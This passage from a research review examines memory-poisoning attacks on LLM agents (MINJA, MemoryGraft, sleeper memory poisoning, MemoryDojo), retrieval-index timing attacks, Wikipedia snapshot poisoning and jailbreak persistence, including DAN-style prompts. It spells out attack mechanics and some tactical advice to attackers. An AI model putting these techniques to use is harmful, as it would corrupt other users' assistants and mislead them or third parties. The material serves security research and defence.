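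The last attack in the table poisons only one person's memory at a time, so the attacks further down are not simply improvements on those above.

### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

MINJA targets agents that learn from past work. When such an agent receives a question, it searches its memory for similar earlier questions and puts them in the context window with the reasoning it used to answer them. The model treats these records as examples to follow, so it may copy a false step in one of them.

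Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's records whenever a doctor asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under B. If the agent accepts this, it includes the false link in its reasoning and saves the exchange. A question with this claim attached doesn't look much like a doctor's question, so a later search might not return it. The attacker repeats the process, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. The agent keeps producing the false link because the earlier poisoned records now serve as its examples. By the end, the memory contains an ordinary question paired with corrupted reasoning.

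Dong and colleagues tested this on agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the corrupted reasoning for 98.2 per cent of the attacker's queries and for 76.8 per cent of later queries about the target. Success rates ranged from 57 per cent for swapping one patient for another to 98.9 per cent for redirecting shoppers on GPT-4o.

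The 76.8 per cent success rate covers both retrieval and action, since it is based on answers to new questions after the attacker had finished. By then the attacker had sent 10 or 15 different attack queries for each target, so it isn't the success rate of a single attempt. The attack also depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account where memories are separate, but that is much harder than asking questions.

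### What changed when the memory held genuine records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that MINJA's high rates came from idealised conditions, particularly a memory with little in it. They attacked a health-record agent with 50 wordings of the false claim, first when its memory was empty and then when it held six genuine records. Four of these were general health queries, and two concerned the patient whose records the attacker wanted to misdirect. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

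| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | about 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A genuine question about patient A names only patient A, so it is closer to a doctor's new question than an attacker's text that names two patients is. When the agent retrieved only three records, they were therefore usually genuine, but when it retrieved ten, the poisoned ones were included again because there were so few records to choose from. Llama, by contrast, accepted almost all the poisoned entries but followed the genuine examples when it was given three records per question.

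In the last two rows, the attacker sent four attack queries instead of two. Sunil and colleagues found that doubling the queries made no significant difference by itself, so the extra places probably account for the rise.

This is a small study, with one pair of patients, one test question and two modest models. Some of the percentages, such as 6.67 for GPT-4o-mini in one version of the six-record test, can't come from exactly 50 trials, so some runs were probably left out. Still, Dong and colleagues had found a similar drop. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate of the patient swap fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent. They suggest that the search has more trouble finding the poisoned records because questions about different patients are short and similar.

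Their other two tests showed no such drop. Swapping one medication for another still worked 88.9 per cent of the time with 100 harmless queries, and redirecting shoppers worked 97.8 per cent of the time. So the criticism holds for patient records but not for every agent. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital where the agent's memory holds millions of records. That seems likely for questions staff ask every day, but an unusual question may have few close matches even in a large memory.

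### False records of successful work

MemoryGraft also exploits the way an agent copies its past successes, but the attacker never has to query it. Srivastava and He attacked DataInterpreter, an agent from the MetaGPT framework that analyses data by writing and running code. The agent saves a record of each successful task and retrieves similar records when it starts a new one.

The attacker supplies a note that looks like ordinary project documentation and contains code. When the agent runs it, the code creates a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. Each poisoned record presents an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a data check or uploading files to an outside server, as a safe method that has worked before.

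The researchers then gave the agent 12 routine data-analysis requests. It retrieved 48 records in total, 23 of which (47.9 per cent) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9 per cent of the store. The agent combined the results of a keyword search and a vector search, so a poisoned record had to rank highly in only one of the two searches.

That 47.9 per cent covers only the second of the three steps. Srivastava and He write that the agent went on to adopt the shortcuts, but not how often. They wrote both the poisoned records and the test requests, and they acknowledge that their attacker knows which files the agent will read. An agent that runs code from any document it opens has a more urgent problem than its memory, because an attacker could use the same code to steal files directly. It would be more worrying if an agent saved a false success story from plain text, a possibility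 that Dash and colleagues later tested.

### A false fact about the user

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published an attack that needs only a document that the victim's assistant reads. The document gets the assistant to save something untrue about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink or a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory can remain unused until a relevant conversation.

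They wanted one template that would work with many documents and many false memories. To find it, they had one language model propose templates and another explain why attempts had failed, repeating this until the templates improved. They could also reword the false memory, without changing its meaning, to make it more similar to questions the user might later ask.

The researchers tested the first step on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or character, or how the assistant should talk to the user. In the other 200, it was about what an agent should do with its tools. For the later steps, the researchers put false memories in the store themselves and started new sessions, because a model that seldom saved them in the first step would have left too few cases to study.

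The table gives results for applications in which the model saves its own notes. The two right-hand columns cover only sessions that were on a related topic and already had the false memory in the context window.

| Model | Saved: preferences and behaviour | Saved: agent actions | Acted on, if retrieved: conversation | Acted on, if retrieved: agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
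| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

The paper's abstract reports that poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. This figure, from the last column, covers only sessions that retrieved the memory, so it excludes cases where the document failed to get the memory saved or a later session didn't retrieve it. The introduction describes 60 to 89 per cent as the rate at which later sessions retrieved the memories, but the results show that rate to be 94 to 98 per cent for related agent tasks.

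A high rate at one step can overstate how often the whole attack succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on a retrieved memory in 60 per cent of related agent tasks, close to the rate for the other models, but it saved only 6.5 per cent of the memories meant to change an agent's actions. Multiplying these rates by its retrieval rate of 94 per cent gives an end-to-end rate of just under 4 per cent. For GPT-5.5 in conversation, the same calculation gives about 50 per cent, despite a saving rate of 99.8 per cent.

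Pulipaka and colleagues also report end-to-end success rates. When the later request was on a related topic, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of conversations and 3.0 to 66.0 per cent of agent tasks, depending on the model. When the topic was unrelated, it succeeded in at most 1 per cent of conversations and 5 per cent of agent tasks, because the memory manager rarely retrieved the false memory and the models mostly did not use it when it was retrieved.

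How often an assistant saves false memories depends on the application as well as the model. With a separate memory manager, GPT-5.5's saving rate for preferences and behaviour fell from 99.8 to 75.0 per cent and Claude's from 64.2 to 13.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini application. Claude still resisted most of the agent-action memories in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its resistance came at least partly from its training.

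Searching for a good template mattered more for some models than for others. An earlier method, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, worked on the two GPT models less than 5 per cent of the time and never on Claude, but it already worked on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek in 62 to 79 per cent of the tests about preferences and behaviour. When the researchers repeated a selection of successful attacks by hand on live web interfaces, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the laboratory set-up was realistic, but it does not give a success rate for the products because the selected attacks had already worked.

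### Agents that save and load more freely

Dash and colleagues studied how an agent's design affects the risk. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in which an agent encounters planted text during tasks such as handling email, files and web pages. They divided the attacks into six classes and tested them on OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. OpenClaw can't turn finished tasks into skills, so one class does not apply to it.

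| Attack class | How the text gets into memory | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction | repeats a claim until it looks important enough for the summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
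| Policy-conformant fact | states a false fact of the kind the agent saves | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | describes a success that never happened | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Skill procedure | adds a harmful step to a task that the agent saves as a skill | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The study reports an average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent and an average retrieval success rate of 41.05 per cent. Each figure is the midpoint between the results for two very different agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, so neither is representative of either agent. "Attack success" means only that the agent saved the planted instruction. "Retrieval success", despite its name, is the share of those cases in which the agent's behaviour in a second session reflected the saved instruction. Multiplying the two rates for each class and then averaging gives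 an end-to-end rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily HERMES writes and reads memory. It has a broader policy on what to save, and it starts summarising once its memory reaches 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can help bring about. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. They conclude that agents designed to save and load memory more freely, which helps with long tasks, are easier to exploit.

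Two agents are a small sample for such a general conclusion. HERMES and OpenClaw also differ in several ways at once, and both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The claim about loading does have independent support, because Xie and colleagues found that text in automatically loaded stores always came back. The claim about saving rests mainly on MPBench. Some of its tests, including those on email and web browsing, labeled the planted text as untrusted, which may have made the agents more careful than they would be in normal use.

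The low score for false facts on OpenClaw is only partly reassuring, because HERMES saved this kind of text nearly two-thirds of the time. The text contains no command for a filter to detect, only a false claim such as a made-up company rule about where to enter a password.

### What the planted note tries to change

Xie and colleagues found that false facts were much easier to exploit than other kinds of planted text. The end-to-end success rate was 73.6 per cent for attacks that changed a fact the agent relied on, 35.5 per cent for those that changed how it used its tools, and 6.8 per cent for those that changed its preferences between options. They explain that an agent can accept a new fact without giving anything up, whereas a new preference has to override its existing criteria.

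Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, measured high rates for memories about preferences and behaviour, probably because they tested a different situation. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the planted preference competed with existing criteria for the choice. A user who asks for a drink recommendation without naming a brand gives the assistant no such criteria, so it relies on a note about a favourite brand.

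A planted rule can also harm someone other than the user. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that leads an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. This harms the company that should have received the money, even though it never used the agent. Someone later deletes the note, but the agent has already saved the rule.

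Wang and colleagues tested 288 cases on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the rule came from outside content, it changed 59 to 76 per cent of the later decisions, depending on the agent and model. This range is conditional too, because it includes only cases in which the agent had saved the rule. The first session also asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers allowed a second attempt if the agent saved nothing to memory. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often an agent would save such a rule during normal work.

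In a smaller test, they exposed Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, to the attack only once and counted every case. A seller's image on a web page contained a request to remember to rank that seller first. The agent saved the request 52.5 per cent of the time and ranked the seller first in 40 per cent of later sessions, compared with 2.5 per cent when the image was clean. The request worked about as well in plain text, at 42.5 per cent, so a filter that checks only text would miss an effective image attack.

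Users may have little chance of noticing. In the main test's cases where a rule from outside content had been saved, the agent followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour, such as looping or contradicting itself, an average of 55.7 per cent of the time. In the expense example, the user would receive a complete summary that names the wrong recipient.

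## How long does a planted text keep working?

Most tests of memory poisoning plant a text and then check a single later session. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), for example, one session plants an instruction, two harmless sessions follow, and the attack succeeds if a request in the fourth session triggers the instruction. Such tests don't show whether the planted text would still work in the thirtieth session, or after a company has updated its documents.

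The answer also depends on whether "working" means that the application still stores the text, that later sessions still retrieve it, or that it still changes what the model does. An application may store a text long after searches stop returning it, and searches may keep returning it after the model stops acting on it. *BMA* (2026), which presents an attack on agent memory, counts an attack as a success only if it meets all three conditions. An operator who checks only the model's behaviour can easily mistake a dormant text for one that is gone.

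The text may also change in storage, because many memory systems extract facts from a conversation and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that an agent saves the attacker's words directly. Its attack disguises the trigger phrase as a name, since models tend to keep names word for word when rewriting text.

### How small chances add up

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant has a 0.9 chance of saving a planted note and, if it does, a 0.18 chance in each later session of retrieving the note and acting on it. In any later session, the attack then works on about 16 per cent of targeted users. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of sessions, as it does for a rarely retrieved document, but is multiplied by the chance that the assistant saved the note. For ten independent sessions, this gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.82^10), or about 0.78.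 More sessions can never raise it above 0.9, because the attack can't work if the assistant didn't save the note.

This result depends heavily on the sessions being independent. Suppose instead that the note works in every session for 18 per cent of the users who have it and never works for the others. The average per-session rate is the same, but after ten sessions the attack has still reached only 16 per cent of the users it targeted. A per-session rate therefore can't show whether an attack harms a few people constantly or many people occasionally. To find out, researchers have to follow the same agent through many sessions.

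### Following one poisoned observation

*MemoryDojo*, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, tested planted text in 155 series of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long. The tasks covered office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each run, the researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context window. The attacker wanted the agent to do something specific, such as send a certain email, transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

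The comparison covered five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and their relations, and Mem0 extracts a list of facts. Memora links its facts to records of the sessions they came from. Letta has searchable layers and a core memory, which the agent sees in every session.

The table covers the 93 series that stay within one setting, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. "Stored" is the share of runs in which the memory held at least part of the text's meaning right after the first session. "Retrieved" and "later tasks affected" are shares of all tasks after that session. "Runs affected" is the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once after that session. Each cell gives the figure for a plain version of the text, then the figure for a version that another model had revised repeatedly in a separate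 practice environment, using reports on where earlier drafts had failed.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.8% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
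| Memora | 97.8% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

How often a system stores a planted text is a poor guide to how often it retrieves it. Graphiti stored the plain text almost every time but returned it for only a third of later tasks. It keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns the relations it has extracted. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, those relations left out the attacker's text. Mem0 failed to store the text in about two runs out of five, but its retrieval rate over all runs was nearly as high as its storage rate, so a stored text probably came back for most tasks.

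The storage figure comes from a single check just after planting, so it doesn't show how many texts were still stored at the end. A later retrieval proves that some form of the text survived, but a text that isn't retrieved may be either lost or still stored.

Revising the text helped mainly by making the agent more likely to obey it. When Letta retrieved the plain text, the agent acted on it 24 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the revised text. On all five systems, the plain text succeeded more often in the session where the agent first read it than in later tasks, while the revised text succeeded more often in later tasks. On A-MEM, the revised text succeeded in 19 per cent of first sessions and 44 per cent of later tasks. This is not surprising, because the researchers selected the revised text for its effect on later tasks, but a real attacker could do the same. A security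 team that tested for such an attack on A-MEM only in the first session would measure less than half of the later success rate.

### A few runs affected again and again

The plain-text results for Letta show that the outcomes of a real agent's later tasks can be far from independent. The attack affected 15.3 per cent of later tasks and 16.7 per cent of runs. If each later task had had an independent 15.3 per cent chance of being affected, about 65 per cent of runs would have been affected, given their lengths. Runs averaged between seven and eight later tasks, and the figures imply that affected runs averaged about seven affected tasks. Unless the affected runs were unusually long, the agent must have followed the attacker in nearly every task once it had started.

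Letta's core memory is the likely reason. The agent receives text in that block without searching for it, but has to search for anything stored elsewhere. In one run with the revised text, a poisoned core block from the first session was still at the top of the memories that the agent received in the twentieth.

The other systems show the same pattern less strongly. If sessions were independent, the plain text would have affected 75 per cent of runs on A-MEM and 42 per cent on Graphiti, but the researchers found 45.7 and 24.7 per cent. So the accumulation formula overestimates how many users an attack reaches when it uses a chance per session averaged over all users. It also underestimates the danger to a user whose assistant has already misbehaved once, because that user probably has one of the memories that keep working. Testers therefore learn more from one session with each of ten poisoned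 agents than from ten sessions with the same agent.

### Decline and copying

A second set of tests mixed tasks from all four settings, in series of up to 60 sessions. On four of the five systems, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks from the 31st session after planting onwards than in the first ten. Most of them also retrieved the planted text less often. Letta was again the exception. The attack affected about 15 per cent of its tasks throughout, and it kept retrieving the text for more than half of them.

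The evidence for later sessions is thin because only six of the 31 mixed series reach a thirty-first session after planting, although the researchers ran each with four different attacker goals. The subject of the task made a clearer difference. Depending on the memory system, the attack affected 11 to 38 per cent of later tasks in the setting the attacker targeted and 0 to 6 per cent of tasks elsewhere. A planted banking instruction may therefore seem to stop working while a user plans a holiday, then work again when the user next pays a bill.

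Even a modest decline in a planted text's chance of success greatly lowers the total risk. If the invented 0.18 chance falls by a fifth with each session, the chance of at least one success in ten sessions is 0.52 instead of 0.78. Most of the danger then comes soon after planting, and further sessions can raise the chance only to about 0.55, whereas without the decline it would approach 0.9.

Copies of the planted text counteract this decline. When an agent follows a planted instruction, its record of the session may describe the action or repeat the instruction, and the memory system saves that record as a new memory. Of the later sessions that retrieved the attacker's text, 18 to 40 per cent retrieved at least one such copy with the plain text, and 37 to 63 per cent did with the revised text. The researchers suggest that several memories with the same message may make the instruction look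 like an established practice.

They use "persistence" only for retrieval of the original entry and call the copying "propagation", though both are persistence in the broader sense. On some systems, more than one in eight of the sessions that retrieved the revised text retrieved only copies, so deleting just the original is not enough. *BMA* likewise uses a separate success rate for memories derived from the planted one.

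Copying may be more common in ordinary products than in this benchmark. The researchers left retrieved memories out of the record they saved after each session, to stop old memories from being copied automatically. The planted text could spread only through what the agent wrote, did or read during the task. An application that summarises its entire context window would not have this protection.

### When the memory is already in use

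A planted text has little competition when an agent starts with an empty memory. To test a more realistic case, the researchers loaded each agent with an average of 48 harmless conversations, about 500 messages in all, then repeated the mixed series.

| Memory system | Retrieved: empty memory | Retrieved: after about 50 sessions | Later tasks affected: empty memory | Later tasks affected: after about 50 sessions |
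|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The systems stored the text about as often as before, so the fall came after storage. When A-MEM and Memora retrieved the text, the agent acted on it about 12 per cent of the time in both conditions, so the existing memories protected the agent by taking up places in the search results. The researchers suggest that Letta's existing memories also influenced what it put in the core block. Sunil and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a health-record agent with only six genuine records.

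An attack that succeeds on a small share of tasks can still affect many users, and one unwanted bank transfer may be enough for the attacker. With Memora, the attack succeeded on 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and these successes were spread over 45 per cent of runs, because the series averaged about 21 later tasks and the successes were much less concentrated than with Letta.

Whether existing memories weaken a planted text also depends on the memory system's design. In another test, the researchers planted the revised text halfway through a series of tasks instead of at the start. On Letta, this cut the share of later tasks affected from 46 per cent to under 7 per cent, but on Mem0 the share rose slightly, from 21 to 25 per cent. An attacker targeting a system like Letta may therefore do best to plant text when a user has just begun using the assistant.

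Developers can't simply copy this protection by retrieving fewer memories. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) varied memory writing, management and retrieval separately on 11 models, and found that usefulness and risk were coupled at the retrieval stage. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that safety violations caused by memory increased as memory accumulated, across eight memory designs. So an agent whose behaviour gets worse over many sessions has not necessarily been attacked.

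### Attacks that wait

Some attacks are meant to do nothing at first. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, an assistant professor at the University of Regina describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes gradually.

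According to this account, evaluations that judged each step separately could miss both slow drift and backdoor triggers, whose effects appeared only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more suspicious at one stage, then less suspicious, before the attack took effect. A monitor that stopped investigating as soon as the agent's behaviour returned to normal would miss such an attack.

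The article gives no success rates, so it can't show how often delayed attacks work or how long the delay can be. But its argument for testing whole sequences is consistent with the *MemoryDojo* results, where the revised text worked better later than at first.

These delays are measured in sessions, which don't correspond to a fixed length of time. Ten sessions might take a busy programmer one morning and an occasional user most of a year. An experiment that runs 60 sessions in a row also leaves out the software updates, expiry dates and model replacements that come with the passage of time. A planted text could survive 60 quick sessions and disappear with next week's update, or it could remain for months in the account of someone who rarely logs in.

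### How long a document stays in a retrieval database

Calendar time matters more for a retrieval database, because the application usually searches its own copy of each document. If someone corrects a poisoned wiki page, the application keeps using the old text until it refreshes its index. A refresh may still leave a deleted page in place unless the software checks for deletions. Several AI tools may also hold copies of the same page and refresh them at different times. Restoring an old backup can bring back a deleted document.

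Suppose a false statement stays on a wiki page for one hour before someone corrects it, and the application refreshes its index once a week. If the edit comes at a random time, the refresh has a 1 in 168 chance of copying the false statement into the index, where it would then stay for a week. With a daily refresh, the chance is 1 in 24 and the statement would stay for a day. In both cases, the false statement spends an average of one hour in the index.

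An attacker who knows the schedule can do far better by making the edit just before the refresh. The false version then almost certainly enters the index and stays there for a week, or for a day on the faster schedule. Frequent refreshes therefore help most against an attacker who can predict them.

A planted document can also lose its effect while it is still in the index. Newer documents on the same subject may outrank it, although a correction worded differently from the user's question may not. People may stop asking the question that the attacker prepared for.

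Replacing the embedding model changes every score. Vectors from two models are not comparable, so the operator has to recompute the whole index, but the planted text stays in it with a new vector. A text written for one embedding model may then drop out of the results, as Thornton's small test at a network-security company suggests. Confundo's texts, written for several embedding models, would probably survive such a change more often.

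A new language model can weaken a planted text or make it work again, as DenialRAG's uneven results on successive GPT models showed. *MemoryDojo* also tested the texts it had revised for GPT-5.6-Luna on other models, while changing the model that manages the memory. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned the attacker's text for 38 per cent of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 0.3 per cent of them. With Memora, the same change of model raised the share of affected tasks from 30 to 49 per cent. An operator therefore can't assume that an attack that stops working after one upgrade will still fail after the next.

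These factors might shorten or lengthen a planted document's life, but they don't establish a typical lifetime. The experiments on the database attacks described earlier measured success rates, but did not follow a planted document through months of edits, refreshes and upgrades to measure how long it kept working.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Work on training data provides the clearest measurements of how timing can preserve a short-lived edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, examined Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes. People who train models on Wikipedia usually download one of its periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after volunteers undo it on the live site.

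Wikipedia archived its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day, with several programs each working through a list of articles in order. An attacker therefore had to predict when a program would reach a particular article. If the previous snapshot reached it five hours after starting, the next would probably reach it after about five hours too. Most of the researchers' predictions were within roughly 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

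Carlini and colleagues then used 18 months of editing records to see how long edits lasted before someone reverted them. About 32 per cent of the reversions took more than an hour. Allowing for the risk that an edit would be reverted before the snapshot or made too late to be included, they conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles with one attempt at each. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

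These are calculations, since the researchers made no malicious edits. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale. An attacker with a single target would be less likely to be blocked and could try again at the next snapshot.

The figures don't apply directly to retrieval databases. A model trained on a poisoned snapshot might learn nothing from one false sentence, while a retrieval application can show its model that sentence word for word. But an operator can replace an index much more easily than a trained model. A company that loads a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot into its database would keep the malicious edit until it loaded a newer, clean snapshot.

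Refreshing has its own risk, because a web address may have changed owners. The same study examined image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses and found that some of the domains had expired and were for sale. In ten such datasets, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images that people downloaded afterwards. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this attack. Similarly, a retrieval application that fetches its sources again at every refresh could take in text from a page that was harmless when someone approved it but now belongs to an attacker.

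## Do the effects of a jailbreak last?

A jailbreak's effects can last in four ways. The model may refuse fewer requests for the rest of the conversation. The application may save the jailbreak and load it again in new sessions. The same wording may keep working for other people until the developer blocks it. The model's weights may change, which affects every later session.

Strictly speaking, only a saved jailbreak or a change to the model's weights persists. A jailbroken conversation has no influence once a new session starts, and using a jailbreak copied from a website is a new attack.

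### Later requests in the same conversation

In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a jailbroken model keeps answering harmful questions. They used four published methods to attack 15 models with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and then asked another question in the same conversation. Some follow-ups made a different harmful request, while others asked for more about the first answer. Each range in the table runs from the least to the most successful of the four methods.

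| Model | Harmful answers after a change of subject | Harmful answers to related follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1–3% | 11–19% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3–11% | 10–18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8–11% | 25–40% |
| Mistral 7B | 38–62% | 59–93% |
| Zephyr | 65–72% | 71–87% |
| Average of all 15 models | 20–29% | 53–65% |

The columns count different conversations, so the gap between them doesn't show how much a change of subject helps. The researchers asked related follow-ups only when the first jailbreak had worked, but they changed the subject whether it had worked or not. The middle column therefore includes many conversations in which the model had refused the first request.

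The main results also do not show how much of the follow-up's success the jailbreak caused. Measuring that would require asking the same questions after a harmless first message, since a weakly trained model such as Zephyr may answer many of them anyway. The follow-up sometimes succeeded after the first attack had failed, at an average rate of 9 to 11 per cent depending on the method.

Yang and colleagues also report a "gain", the share of questions that a model answered as a follow-up but not as an opening request. It averaged 9 to 12 per cent. However, they asked 3,200 follow-ups, apparently drawn from the same 320 requests, so each question had about ten chances to succeed as a follow-up, and some of the gain may come from this repetition. When they raised the number of follow-ups per conversation opening from 10 to 200, the gain nearly doubled on the two models they tested.

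In longer conversations with Llama 2 7B, the success rate after a change of subject was 3.75 per cent in the second turn and 78 per cent in the third. The 78 per cent figure appears to cover only conversations in which the second question had already succeeded, or about 120 of the 3,200. If so, the third question succeeded in about 3 per cent of all conversations. Within the smaller group, the model usually kept answering, and the success rate was 80 per cent in the fourth turn and 67 per cent in the fifth.

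The original jailbreak is still in the context window when the user asks the next question. The follow-up may succeed because the model is reading the attack again, or because its earlier harmful answer gives it an example to follow. A tester could separate these explanations by deleting the jailbreak and keeping the answer, then doing the reverse.

This also matters when an application replaces old messages with a summary to save space. Yang and colleagues kept the full text, so their results don't cover that case. A summary could weaken the jailbreak's effect by dropping the peculiar wording that made it work, or it could preserve the effect by recording that the assistant had agreed to help with the harmful task.

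The models in this study are old, since the team finished a first draft in June 2024. Newer tests don't necessarily show whether a jailbreak's effects last in newer models, because many stop once an attack succeeds. *ADVERSA* (2026) allowed up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations, but three ended in the first round because the model had fully complied. Those three show how quickly the attack worked, but not what the model would have done next.

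Refusals can also carry over within a conversation. *The Violation State* (2026) describes ChatGPT conversations in which a safety block, once triggered, stopped the user from generating images, including harmless ones. Users got past the block in only 2.5 per cent of sessions. Starting a new conversation restored image generation, so the block applied to the conversation and not the account. However, ChatGPT sometimes suggested trying a different prompt instead of starting a new conversation, and three users asked whether their accounts had been flagged. The study doesn't establish whether the model or a separate filter caused the refusals.

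### A jailbreak saved in memory

A jailbreak can affect new sessions only if the application stores something that weakens the model's refusals when the model reads it again. This could be the jailbreak's original wording, a standing rule about how to treat the user's requests, or a record of an earlier session in which the assistant complied.

A saved jailbreak has to overcome more than a saved false fact does. Models are trained with the aim of making them refuse harmful requests, but nothing in particular makes them reject a false note about the user's favourite brand. The jailbreak must still get past that training in a later session, without the rest of the original conversation. As *MemPoison* pointed out, memory systems also tend to rewrite what they save, so a jailbreak that depends on exact wording may stop working.

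How much an attacker gains from saving a jailbreak depends on whose assistant it is. People often jailbreak their own assistants. Saving the prompt only spares them the few seconds it takes to paste it into a new chat, and it usually affects nobody else's account. An outsider who reaches someone else's assistant through a document gains much more, because the assistant might then obey later malicious instructions that it would otherwise refuse.

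In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe persistence as the strongest recent trend in attacks that come through user input. They cite memory injection as evidence that a user's influence can outlast the original interaction. One of their examples is the attack by Dong and colleagues, which misleads an agent during a task it would normally accept. That attack is not a test of whether a stored note can make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

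*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) argues that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on the context already loaded when the attack arrives, such as a system prompt that gives the model a persona. Most earlier studies tested models in a single plain configuration. A note saved in memory is also prior context, so it could make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. But results for system prompts may not carry over to memories, because a developer writes a system prompt deliberately, whereas a memory may arrive reworded and among dozens of other notes.

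A direct test would start with requests that the assistant refuses when its memory is clean. The tester would jailbreak the assistant in one session, let the application save whatever it normally saves, and make the same requests in a new session without repeating the attack. If the assistant complied more often than an identical assistant that had never been jailbroken, the effect would have persisted. The tester would also have to record what the memory contained. Otherwise, if the assistant refused, the tester couldn't tell whether the application had never saved the jailbreak or the model had received it and still refused.

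### Old prompts on new models

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how long jailbreak prompts circulate online. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, which they grouped by similar wording into 131 families.

The longest-lived family, which included prompts telling ChatGPT that it was in a special "developer mode", circulated for 280 days. The family around the original DAN prompt (short for "do anything now"), which asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules, lasted 276 days. About 91 per cent of families had fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller families circulated for 42 days on average.

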